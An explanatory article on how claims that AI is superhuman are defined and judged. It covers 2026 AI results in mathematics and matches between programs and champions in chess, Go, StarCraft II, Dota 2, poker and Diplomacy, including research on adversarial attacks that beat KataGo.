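# Claims that AI is superhuman, and how experts have judged them: the case of mathematics in 2026

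## What it means to call an AI system superhuman

People call an artificial intelligence (AI) system superhuman when it does better than humans at some activity. Developers and experts have used the word for programs that play chess and Go, for a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and, in 2026, for systems that do mathematics. Such a claim compares a system with some group of humans, at some task, under some conditions. Speakers often leave one or more of these unstated, and part of the 2026 argument over mathematics is between people who assume different groups, tasks or conditions.

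The argument grew out of results from a single year. In May 2026 an internal reasoning model at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disproved the planar unit distance conjecture, as *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts. In July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival developer, announced that the company's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, the high point of the month covered in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. In August OpenAI announced results on ten more problems. In September it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, as Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* notes. In October OpenAI released results on 372 problems, the subject of Scott Aaronson's essay *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November Alpöge released a proof of the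 Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude.

### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), mathematics involves spotting patterns, framing definitions and conjectures, and then proving the resulting statements from axioms. An axiom is a starting assumption that mathematicians accept without proof. A proof is a chain of reasoning in which every step follows logically from the axioms or from something already proved, and a theorem is a statement that has been proved. A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has yet proved. An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has yet answered with an accepted proof, such as whether an unsettled conjecture is true.

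A conjecture can fall in a way that a theorem cannot. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published one line of arithmetic:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

That line is a counterexample to Euler's conjecture, meaning a single case that shows a general statement to be false. Finding millions of cases that fit the conjecture would not have proved it, because it covers infinitely many. Anyone with a calculator can check the line in a minute, but finding it took a computer search, so machines were already outdoing people at one mathematical task sixty years ago.

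### The parts of a superhuman claim

A complete superhuman claim has five parts: a task, a comparator, the resources each side may use, a measure of success and a margin.

The task is one well-specified activity, such as settling a given conjecture. It belongs to a domain, a whole practice such as mathematics, and success at the task does not automatically extend to the domain. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, takes as a motto William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. If Thurston was right, a machine that settled every conjecture on a list would have done only part of a mathematician's work. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) likewise describes conceptual discovery and understanding as the creative core of mathematics.

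Whoever claims that an AI system is superhuman usually also picks the task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an analysis of how to adjudicate claims about advanced AI, objects to definitions based on outperforming humans mainly because the claimant can enlarge or narrow the set of tasks after the results are in. It concedes that a result is not false just because the claimant chose the test. A disproof of a famous conjecture, for example, is valid no matter who chose the conjecture, but the choice affects how far one can generalise from the result.

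The comparator is the human performance against which an AI system is measured. It can be that of an ordinary adult, the average expert, the best living individual, a team, or everything the profession has ever achieved, and these standards differ enormously. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures systems against a well-educated adult, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on that measure. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls a joke from lectures in July 2025 that AI was about as good as the twelve-year-old Terence Tao, who won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a child and later a Fields Medal. The comparator in more serious claims is often less exact than the one in this joke.

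A human baseline, meaning a measured human score, depends on who took the test. Epoch AI, a research group, organised a competition to find out how well humans do on its FrontierMath problems. As it acknowledges in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, most teams were a roughly even mix of undergraduates and experts, and the participants came largely from the Boston area, where few people specialise in analysis. A higher score from an AI system would therefore show only that it had beaten those teams. Google DeepMind's follow-up work on measuring AI, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), finds that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance.

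Resources are time, money and the number of copies of a system that may work at once. Developers often let a model write many solutions and then choose the best one. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares this to several students working separately and then meeting to pick which answer to hand in, which the Olympiad does not allow its human contestants to do. Research efforts use far more resources. *Will AI kill us all* says OpenAI's September effort used as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars of computing. That far exceeds the resources of one professor with a blackboard, but the gap seems much smaller when the comparison is with the whole community that has worked on fluid equations since the nineteenth century. Which comparison is fair depends on whom the claimant meant to compare the AI with.

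Whether an AI system is superhuman on a given budget also depends on the year, because computing costs are falling. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A system that outperforms humans only on a very large budget may, within a few years, do so on a budget that a university department could afford.

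A mathematician in 2026 may well use AI every day, so anyone comparing an AI system with human mathematicians has to decide whether the humans can use AI tools. If they can't, the system is measured against a way of working that is going out of use, but if they can, the system is partly being compared with itself.

What counts as doing better than humans depends on the measure. Exams are measured in marks, but research might be measured by the number of open problems solved, their importance, or some quality of the solutions. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, reviewed the machines' successes in August 2026, found that they were mostly counterexamples, and attributed them to wide knowledge and the patience to explore paths that people would think unpromising. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that Gowers proposed a harder test, which is to prove theorems by methods that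 are new and surprising but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". Unlike a count of solved problems, this test depends on how a system reached its answer, so the two measures can rate the same result differently. Tao studied Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, thought it highly unlikely that brute force had found it, so a counterexample can also contain an idea.

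The margin is how much better the system does and how certain that difference is. One extra mark on a six-question exam is a thin margin. If a system solves a problem in days that had been open for decades, the margin seems wide, but how wide depends on how hard people had been trying to solve it.

### Published definitions

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced a percentile scale to bring order to discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a human at most tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets five grades above a zero level for ordinary software. An Emerging system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th. A Superhuman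 system outperforms all humans. The percentiles count only people who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing compares the system with fluent, literate adults. Each grade has a narrow version, for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one.

Morris and colleagues apply their top grade, Superhuman, strictly. They place the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo one grade lower, at Exceptional, although both had beaten champions. They reserve Superhuman for later game programs such as Stockfish and AlphaZero, and for AlphaFold, which they judge to predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence better than the world's top scientists. They call these placings approximate, and a later paper by Genewein and colleagues, which shares two authors with theirs, lists AlphaGo as superhuman in a single domain. The gap between the top two grades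 matters in mathematics because, in a profession of 50,000 people, a system at the 99th percentile would still have 500 people ahead of it, probably including most of those who settle famous problems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, works with the 99th-percentile grade and leaves superintelligence for later.

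In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. No mathematical result could by itself show that a system meets this definition, because mathematics is only one domain.

Genewein and colleagues keep the phrase "virtually all" but compare AI with organisations instead of individuals. Under their definition, an artificial superintelligence must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts can use only the technology of 2010. This restriction stops the human threshold from moving as better tools make people more capable. Without it, humans could match any machine by building it and then using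 it.

People tried for decades to settle the unit distance conjecture, but they worked as individuals and small groups, between other duties. Nobody has organised tens of thousands of mathematicians to spend ten years on it. A system that settles an open problem like this in 2026 has outdone past human efforts, which is a lower bar than outperforming the group that Genewein and colleagues imagine.

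For mathematics, the simplest definition comes from Sanjeev Arora, a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton, who spoke at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in September 2025. Humans have proved part of the set of all possible theorems. "A superhuman AI mathematician is one that can prove more theorems than humans have," Arora said, as the journalist Bennie Mols reported in *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician* (2025). This definition compares the AI with all mathematicians in history by the number of theorems proved.

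Counting theorems is a poor way to judge whether a system is superhuman. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, points out that a computer could start from the standard axioms of set theory and repeatedly apply the rules of deduction without regard to meaning. It would soon prove more theorems than humans have, but almost none would be worth reading. Arora's definition could be read more strictly, so that "more" means everything humans have proved and other theorems besides. But given unlimited time, a machine that lists every consequence of the axioms would reach every theorem they can prove, including those humans have proved from them. The stricter reading therefore excludes such a machine only if it also sets a time limit.

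In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Jacob Hilton defines a "vastly superhuman" mathematical AI as one that takes a problem and, within a couple of hours or so, returns a formal proof or disproof, which a computer can check step by step. It must do this for any problem for which a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in about ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that makes the AI roughly ten thousand times faster than the human. Hilton's definition also excludes Litt's monkey, because someone other than the AI chooses the problems.

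These definitions leave the margin vague. The most explicit treatment of it is by Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, which takes its name from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they use. Chojecki groups tasks into families and gives every attempt a quality score between 0 and 1. For each family the standardized margin is

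m = (A − H) / (s / √n)

where A is the AI system's average score, H is the average score of a team of human experts working under identical constraints, n is the number of tasks in the family, and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences, a measure of how much the system's lead varies from one task to another. The lower half of the fraction is the standard error, the amount by which the average lead would typically wobble if one drew a fresh set of similar tasks. A margin of 2 therefore means that the lead is twice as large as its own uncertainty. Chojecki suggests 2 as the threshold, corresponding to about 95% confidence, and asks a superintelligent system to clear it across the families of tasks, along with five further conditions on matters such as cost and self-improvement.

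The formula improves on a bare "better than", but it measures how certain a lead is, not how large it is. Suppose a system beats the experts by 0.02 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.04 and the margin is 0.5, well short of the threshold. With 400 tasks, the standard error drops to 0.01 and the margin rises to 2, even though the system has not improved. A tester with enough tasks can push a tiny advantage past the threshold, so anyone who quotes a standardized margin should also quote the raw difference.

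Open problems distort the formula further because the human score on them is zero by definition. If a system solves four of 100 open problems, each scored as solved or not, its average lead is 0.04, the standard deviation of the differences is about 0.197, and the standard error is about 0.02. The margin is then just above 2, so the formula counts the system as superhuman on the set even though it failed on 96 of the problems. Chojecki's requirement of identical constraints rules out this conclusion, since nobody has given a team of experts the same 100 problems with the same budget and deadline. Claims about solved open problems nearly always lack such a human comparison.

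Side by side, the definitions differ most over who the humans are, and half of them put no limit on time or money.

| Definition | What the system must do | Humans on the other side | Limits on time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | One task (narrow) or most non-physical tasks (general) | Every skilled individual | None stated |
| Bostrom | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans in general | None stated |
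| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Ten years for the humans, about a tenth of that for the system |
| Arora | Prove theorems | Everything humans have proved | None stated |
| Hilton | Settle problems that others pose | One mathematician | Ten years against a couple of hours |
| Chojecki | Every family in a fixed set of tasks | Teams of experts | The same for both sides |

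### Whether humans are the right yardstick

All six definitions assume that human performance is worth measuring against. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, dispute this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that humans are specialists whom evolution shaped for survival in the physical world, and that people feel general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the best chess player in history but, like everyone else, is bad at chess compared with a program that is not hard to write. Beating the best human may therefore mean only that human brains are poorly suited to the task.

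Goldfeder and colleagues would rather measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Their goal is superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do things humans cannot do at all. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected to the premise that human intelligence is not general. They argue that a brain is extremely general in the sense that it can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

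The Carlsen example seriously weakens the inference from "better than every human" to "close to the best possible". It is less of an argument against comparing AI with humans, since the proposed replacement is still defined by exceeding them. Chess programs can be ranked by playing each other, without human players. Open problems in mathematics can't be ranked this way, and mathematicians judge their difficulty largely by how long good people have failed to solve them. Where that human record is most of what anyone knows about difficulty, people will keep measuring AI against it. The comparison is also practically useful because humans have to check and supervise these systems, and as Shah and colleagues observe, supervision gets harder as a system's abilities pull further ahead of the overseer's.

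### Three strengths of claim

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in July 2026 that AI systems are superhuman at some mathematical tasks. This is the weakest useful form of the claim, since a single example is enough to make it true. The computer that disproved a conjecture of Euler's in 1966 would qualify. So would a modern model's memory, since Epoch AI considers AI systems vastly more knowledgeable than even the most erudite human mathematician. The claim is interesting because of the tasks it now covers, which by July 2026 included disproving conjectures that specialists had failed to settle for decades, work that earns a mathematician a reputation.

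A stronger claim is that AI systems are better than professionals at what professionals now do. Testing it would require a list of the tasks that make up their work. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, by the pseudonymous writer dynomight (2026), gives a partial one: thinking up ideas for theorems, trying to prove them, writing things down, and reorganising it all until it is clear. AI can often do in minutes what used to take dynomight hours, but dynomight's impression is that overall productivity has risen by only about 50%, because AI is good at some of these steps and still fairly bad at others. A system can be much faster than any human at a large part of a job and still be far from doing the whole job better. For example, if AI made a third of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, output per hour would rise by half.

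The strongest claim covers everything in the domain, including work that most professionals rarely or never do, such as building theories and inventing definitions, questions and frameworks that others work within for generations. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar definition for games, in which a superhuman system must outperform humans in at least one game and never be outperformed in any. By the same standard, the claim about mathematics is false if people remain better at even one mathematical activity.

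Litt (2026) discusses this strongest version without endorsing it in *The End of Mathematics*, an August talk from a summit at OpenAI. The talk starts from the premise that AI will become "robustly superhuman at mathematics", which Litt says the organisers set for the sake of discussion. In the talk's scenario, which Litt does not offer as a prediction, models take over theory-building and conjecturing as well as proof, but only from 2029. The September essay also takes robustly superhuman systems as a premise, this time as something that will be here soon. Litt writes there that current AI systems "arguably underperform us at theory-building, asking questions, exposition".

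The ability to ask good questions is hard to score, though people have tried. Skuse's *Mathematicians’ New Best Friend?* sets out the Birch test for conjectures made by AI, which the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He described in 2025. A conjecture passes if the machine produced it without human influence, humans can interpret it, and it is interesting enough to make humans want to work on it. He said then, before the results of 2026, that nothing in hundreds of papers over the past decade had passed. A 2021 result on knots from DeepMind failed the third condition, because its finders were able to prove it. He's own 2024 conjecture, about a pattern in elliptic curves that resembles a flock of starlings, failed the first, because people had to choose the algorithm. Arora, on the same panel, guessed that AI will turn out to be good at making conjectures.

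The May result shows how one system can satisfy the weakest claim and fail the strongest. The unit distance problem is to determine how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured a limit. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture, which no human had proved or disproved in eighty years. If the task is to settle that conjecture, the comparator is every mathematician who had worked on it, and the measure is a correct proof or disproof, then the model was superhuman. The model and the mathematicians never had equal resources, which affects how impressive the model's lead is but does not change who settled the conjecture first.

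The strongest claim keeps the same model and comparator but covers everything mathematicians do. Erdős thought of the question, saw that a simple puzzle about dots was worth decades of attention, and guessed an answer precise enough to be disproved. The model started from a problem that was already famous. Li and Litt (2026), in *The Mathematician’s Guide to AI*, credit AI with solving the problem autonomously, but describe current models as weak at building theories and identifying the right questions. If they are right, this model shares those weaknesses and the strongest claim fails. Their judgement dates from September 2026, and Litt warns universities against reorganising around such weaknesses, because the models improve faster than universities change. The claim about what professionals now do is harder to decide from this case, because that would require a score for the model on each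 part of an ordinary working week, and the disproof provides a score for only one part.

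## Matches against champions: chess, Go and other games

A match between a program and a champion settles in advance most of what other claims of superhuman AI leave vague. The rules define the task, the rankings identify the best available human, and the clock limits how long each side may think. The result, such as a checkmate or a final count of territory, doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The match format doesn't settle how much stronger the winner is, but chess players have a standard way of calculating that.

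### Ratings and the number of games

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that chess players use. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the first player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Turned round, the formula converts a match result into a lead: d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)).

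In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in New York. That score implies a lead of about 58 points on the Elo rating scale, which is small, and six games are too few to establish it. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of scoring 3.5 or better over six games, so the result was weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player.

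Shah and colleagues compare the best chess engine's 2024 rating of 3643 with the highest any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, a difference of 761 points. They calculate that the engine would win 98.8% of the time, though this figure is strictly an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win. It is also less precise than it looks. Elo differences are reliable only among players who regularly meet each other or share opponents, and the engine earned its rating against other engines while Carlsen earned his against people.

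### How chess players came to accept the result

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue made a quiet positional move when it could have won pawns, and Kasparov doubted that a computer had chosen the move unaided. He asked to see the logs of its calculations, which IBM refused to release during the match but published later. He had resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon thought he could have drawn, and he lost the last game in 19 moves after a mistake in the opening.

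The conditions also drew complaints. IBM's team could study Kasparov's whole career and adjust the program between games, while Kasparov had no recent Deep Blue games to study. A rematch could have addressed these complaints and added to the small number of games played. Kasparov asked for one, but IBM declined and retired the machine.

Later matches with other programs were inconclusive at first. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew an eight-game match with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew a six-game match with Deep Junior in 2003. In 2005 the Hydra computer beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, 5.5–0.5. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary personal computer, beat Kramnik 4–2, helped by a game in which Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move. No reigning champion has since played a serious match against a leading engine on even terms. In 2009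 a chess program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10.

Kasparov also changed his mind. In late 2016, while finishing a book about the match, he said he had gone through the games with modern engines and now had more respect for IBM's team, but a lower opinion of both his own play and Deep Blue's. Chess players never settled the argument about the second game of 1997, but it stopped mattering because unrelated teams kept getting the same result on cheaper and cheaper hardware.

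### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Computers took much longer to master Go than chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and reached a superhuman level in May 2017, about thirty years later. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs of the time, guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap.

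In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the era, agreed to play it in March 2016 and predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. His forecast was reasonable on the public evidence, since professionals who studied the Fan Hui games judged AlphaGo's play to be below Lee's level. But those games were five months old by the time of the match, and DeepMind had kept training the program.

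AlphaGo won 4–1. Its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Teachers tell students to play it only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of the move. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, recalled that some Go players thought the human operator had put the stone in the wrong place. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, remembered that the colleague commentating there stopped and tried to work out what the move was for.

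Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move, the 78th. According to Demis Hassabis, AlphaGo made a mistake in its reply but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% until around move 87, when the estimate collapsed. Later researchers found much larger errors of this kind, though at the time this one looked like a minor flaw in a program that had already won the match.

Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, had said that AlphaGo could not beat him. Around New Year 2017 an updated version, playing online under the name Master, won all 60 of its fast games against leading professionals, including Ke. Ke wrote afterwards that humans had spent thousands of years refining their tactics, and computers had now shown that they were wrong. In May 2017 he lost a formal match to AlphaGo 3–0. Later that year DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself,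 had beaten the version that played Lee 100–0.

This evidence is uneven. The table shows the implied lead for each match and the chance that an equally strong player would have done at least as well. The last column assumes that half of chess games and no Go games end in draws.

| Match | Score | Implied lead in Elo points | Chance for an equal player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 3.5–2.5 | 58 | 39% |
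| Hydra–Adams, 2005 | 5.5–0.5 | 417 | 0.3% |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2006 | 4–2 | 120 | 19% |
| AlphaGo–Lee, 2016 | 4–1 | 241 | 19% |
| AlphaGo (Master) online, 2016–17 | 60–0 | No finite value | About 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| AlphaGo–Ke, 2017 | 3–0 | No finite value | 13% |

Most of the matches that made headlines are weak evidence on their own. The informal online games are much stronger evidence, although their short time limits favoured the machine. A perfect score doesn't give a finite estimate of the machine's rating lead, but a player whose lead was much below 500 points would have less than a 5% chance of winning 60 games in a row.

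Professionals quickly accepted the result and changed how they play. Silver told an interviewer that during its 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, then dropped some for its own. Top players now study the replacements. Lanctot points to a 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, which found that human play has improved since then. The changes in how professionals play are evidence that a score cannot provide, because experts who thought a program had won through speed or a trick would have little reason to copy its openings.

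### What a handicap measures

Once a program wins every even game, further even games cannot show how much stronger it is. Go players can measure the gap by letting the weaker side start with extra stones on the board and finding how many make the contest equal.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, an open-source program stronger than AlphaGo was. Shin received a two-stone handicap. The Korean journalist 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that he lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, did not mention the handicap.

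The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The newspaper valued the two stones at about 17 points. On that valuation, KataGo outplayed Shin by roughly 12 points in the second game and 5 in the third, although it lost both games. In the second game, Shin tried to protect his head start by opening with a long, complicated corner sequence known as the Flying Dagger, which used up much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up.

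The match is consistent with KataGo being well ahead of any human on even terms. It also limits how large that lead can be under those time controls, which surprised people who had taken KataGo's very high rating to mean that a two-stone handicap could not make up the difference.

### Speed, restrictions and luck

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build and command armies in real time, so speed matters as well as judgement. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than Komincz. Critics replied that during battles it made bursts of more than 1,000 a minute, with a precision no human could match. AlphaStar also received information about every visible part of the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera around.

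DeepMind then trained a version that used a camera, and Komincz beat it in a live game in January 2019. He repeatedly sent a small raiding party into its base, and each time AlphaStar marched its whole army back. The game doesn't isolate the effect of the camera, because the new version had trained for only a short time and Komincz had ten earlier games to learn from.

In its final test, which DeepMind published in October 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the public European server, with a camera view and a limit on how fast it could act. It finished above 99.8% of active players. This was a much fairer comparison, but a smaller claim, since one active player in 500 still ranked above it. DeepMind called the result "Grandmaster level", after the game's top league.

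In Dota 2, a game between teams of five, the argument was over how much of the game the system could play. OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters and banned some items and abilities. Part of OG's skill was choosing among all the characters, so the match did not test everything that had made them champions. OpenAI then opened the system to the public for a few days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games, but 29 teams beat it, 42 times in all.

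Poker has simple rules and doesn't require physical speed, but luck dominates a short match. Suppose a player's result on a single hand has a standard deviation of 15 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the compulsory bets that start each hand), and the better player gains an average of 0.15 big blinds a hand. After 1,000 hands, the standard error of that average is 15/√1,000, or about 0.47 big blinds, which is about three times the true lead. The players would have to play 40,000 hands for the lead to be twice its standard error.

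In 2015 the program Claudico, from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, though its developers described the result as a statistical tie. Its successor, Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands against four professionals in January 2017 and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The organisers dealt each set of cards twice, with the seats reversed the second time, to reduce the effect of luck. Brown and Sandholm estimated the probability of getting such a result by luck at about 1 in 5,000.

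In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown said that at the end of each day his team also gave the professionals a log of every hand the program had held. In ordinary poker an opponent sees perhaps a third of those cards. The players met in the evenings to look for weaknesses, while Libratus spent the nights calculating better responses to the bets they had used against it. Professionals have since adopted its practice of occasionally betting many times the money already in the pot, which experts had associated with bad players.

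In the board game Diplomacy, it is harder to compare a program's skill with people's. Seven players negotiate alliances and then move simultaneously, so a player's score depends on who else is at the table. Dharna and colleagues describe Meta's two programs of 2022, Diplodocus and Cicero, as playing at superhuman levels. There is a good case for this with Diplodocus, which played without conversation and averaged more points than every human who played regularly in a 200-game tournament. Cicero, which negotiated in English, achieved an impressive finish in the top tenth of players in an online league, but some people in the league did better.

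### Blind spots in Go programs

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) quotes Lee Sedol calling AI an "entity that cannot be defeated". In 2022 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, defeated KataGo, which by the usual ratings is far stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee.

The method came from another program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network to predict its moves but could not see the numbers inside it. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early and so won under the scoring rules used for computer Go. *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) reports that some Go players dismissed this as a quirk of one ruleset. The researchers then blocked the trick and trained a new attacker.

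The second attacker found a real weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Wang and colleagues judge KataGo to be much stronger than the best humans when it examines 4,096 positions a move, and the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. When KataGo examined 10 million positions a move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

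The attacker plays Go very badly, and Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly, according to the project's page *Human games*. This result conflicts with the assumption behind Elo ratings that players can be put in a single order of strength. The attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 points. Since KataGo beats professionals, that lead should put the attacker far above every human player.

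Pelrine, a co-author, learned the trick from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would be practically certain to beat anyone.

In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains that KataGo learns by playing itself and that large rings rarely come up in those games. He adds that whether a ring survives depends on many details, such as its size and what is inside it, and that lessons from ordinary groups of stones don't carry over well enough. One contributor to the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* guessed that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand.

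From December 2022, Wu started a small fraction of KataGo's training games from positions containing such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it then won 47% of games with KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's own. A new attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo with a different trick, which got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, but this worked only when KataGo searched relatively few positions. Wu then added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training. Another attacker, using a bigger ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move.

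For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an attacker and then a new attacker against KataGo, repeating this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The ninth-round attacker did better against deeper search, winning 42% of games at 65,536 positions a move.

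The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top professionals, but an attacker beat it in 78% of games, again with a ring. This makes the original network design an unlikely cause of the weakness, though a much larger transformer might behave differently. Self-play remains a possible cause.

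Pelrine repeated several of these attacks by hand, though one took him more than 20 attempts. With the bigger ring, he beat the December 2023 KataGo on his third try, when it was searching 4,096 positions a move. The defences had made the attacks harder but had not stopped them. Shin Jin-seo's two wins in 2026 don't seem to have involved such a trap, so they are separate evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength.

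### Average and worst-case superiority

These results separate two claims that a champion's defeat seems to establish together. Let Eⱼ be a program's expected score against opponent j, and let wⱼ be the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. Then

average score = Σ wⱼEⱼ

worst-case score = the smallest Eⱼ

A program has average superiority if it outscores humans against the opponents it normally meets. It has worst-case superiority if no opponent can find a way to beat it reliably. Suppose a program scores 99.9% in ordinary games, but one game in a thousand is against an attacker who holds it to 2.7%. Its average score is still 99.8%, while its worst-case score is 2.7%. Ordinary matches and ratings measure something close to the average, which is how such a large weakness in KataGo went unnoticed through three years of heavy public use.

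The people closest to the work began to qualify the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the attacking team, said that he and his colleagues had started to write "typically superhuman". *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes further and argues that a program is not superhuman if strong human players can beat it. That follows from a strict definition, under which a system must outperform every human. But Pelrine learned the weakness from a program that had trained for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor, so KataGo lost to a human who had prior help from AI.

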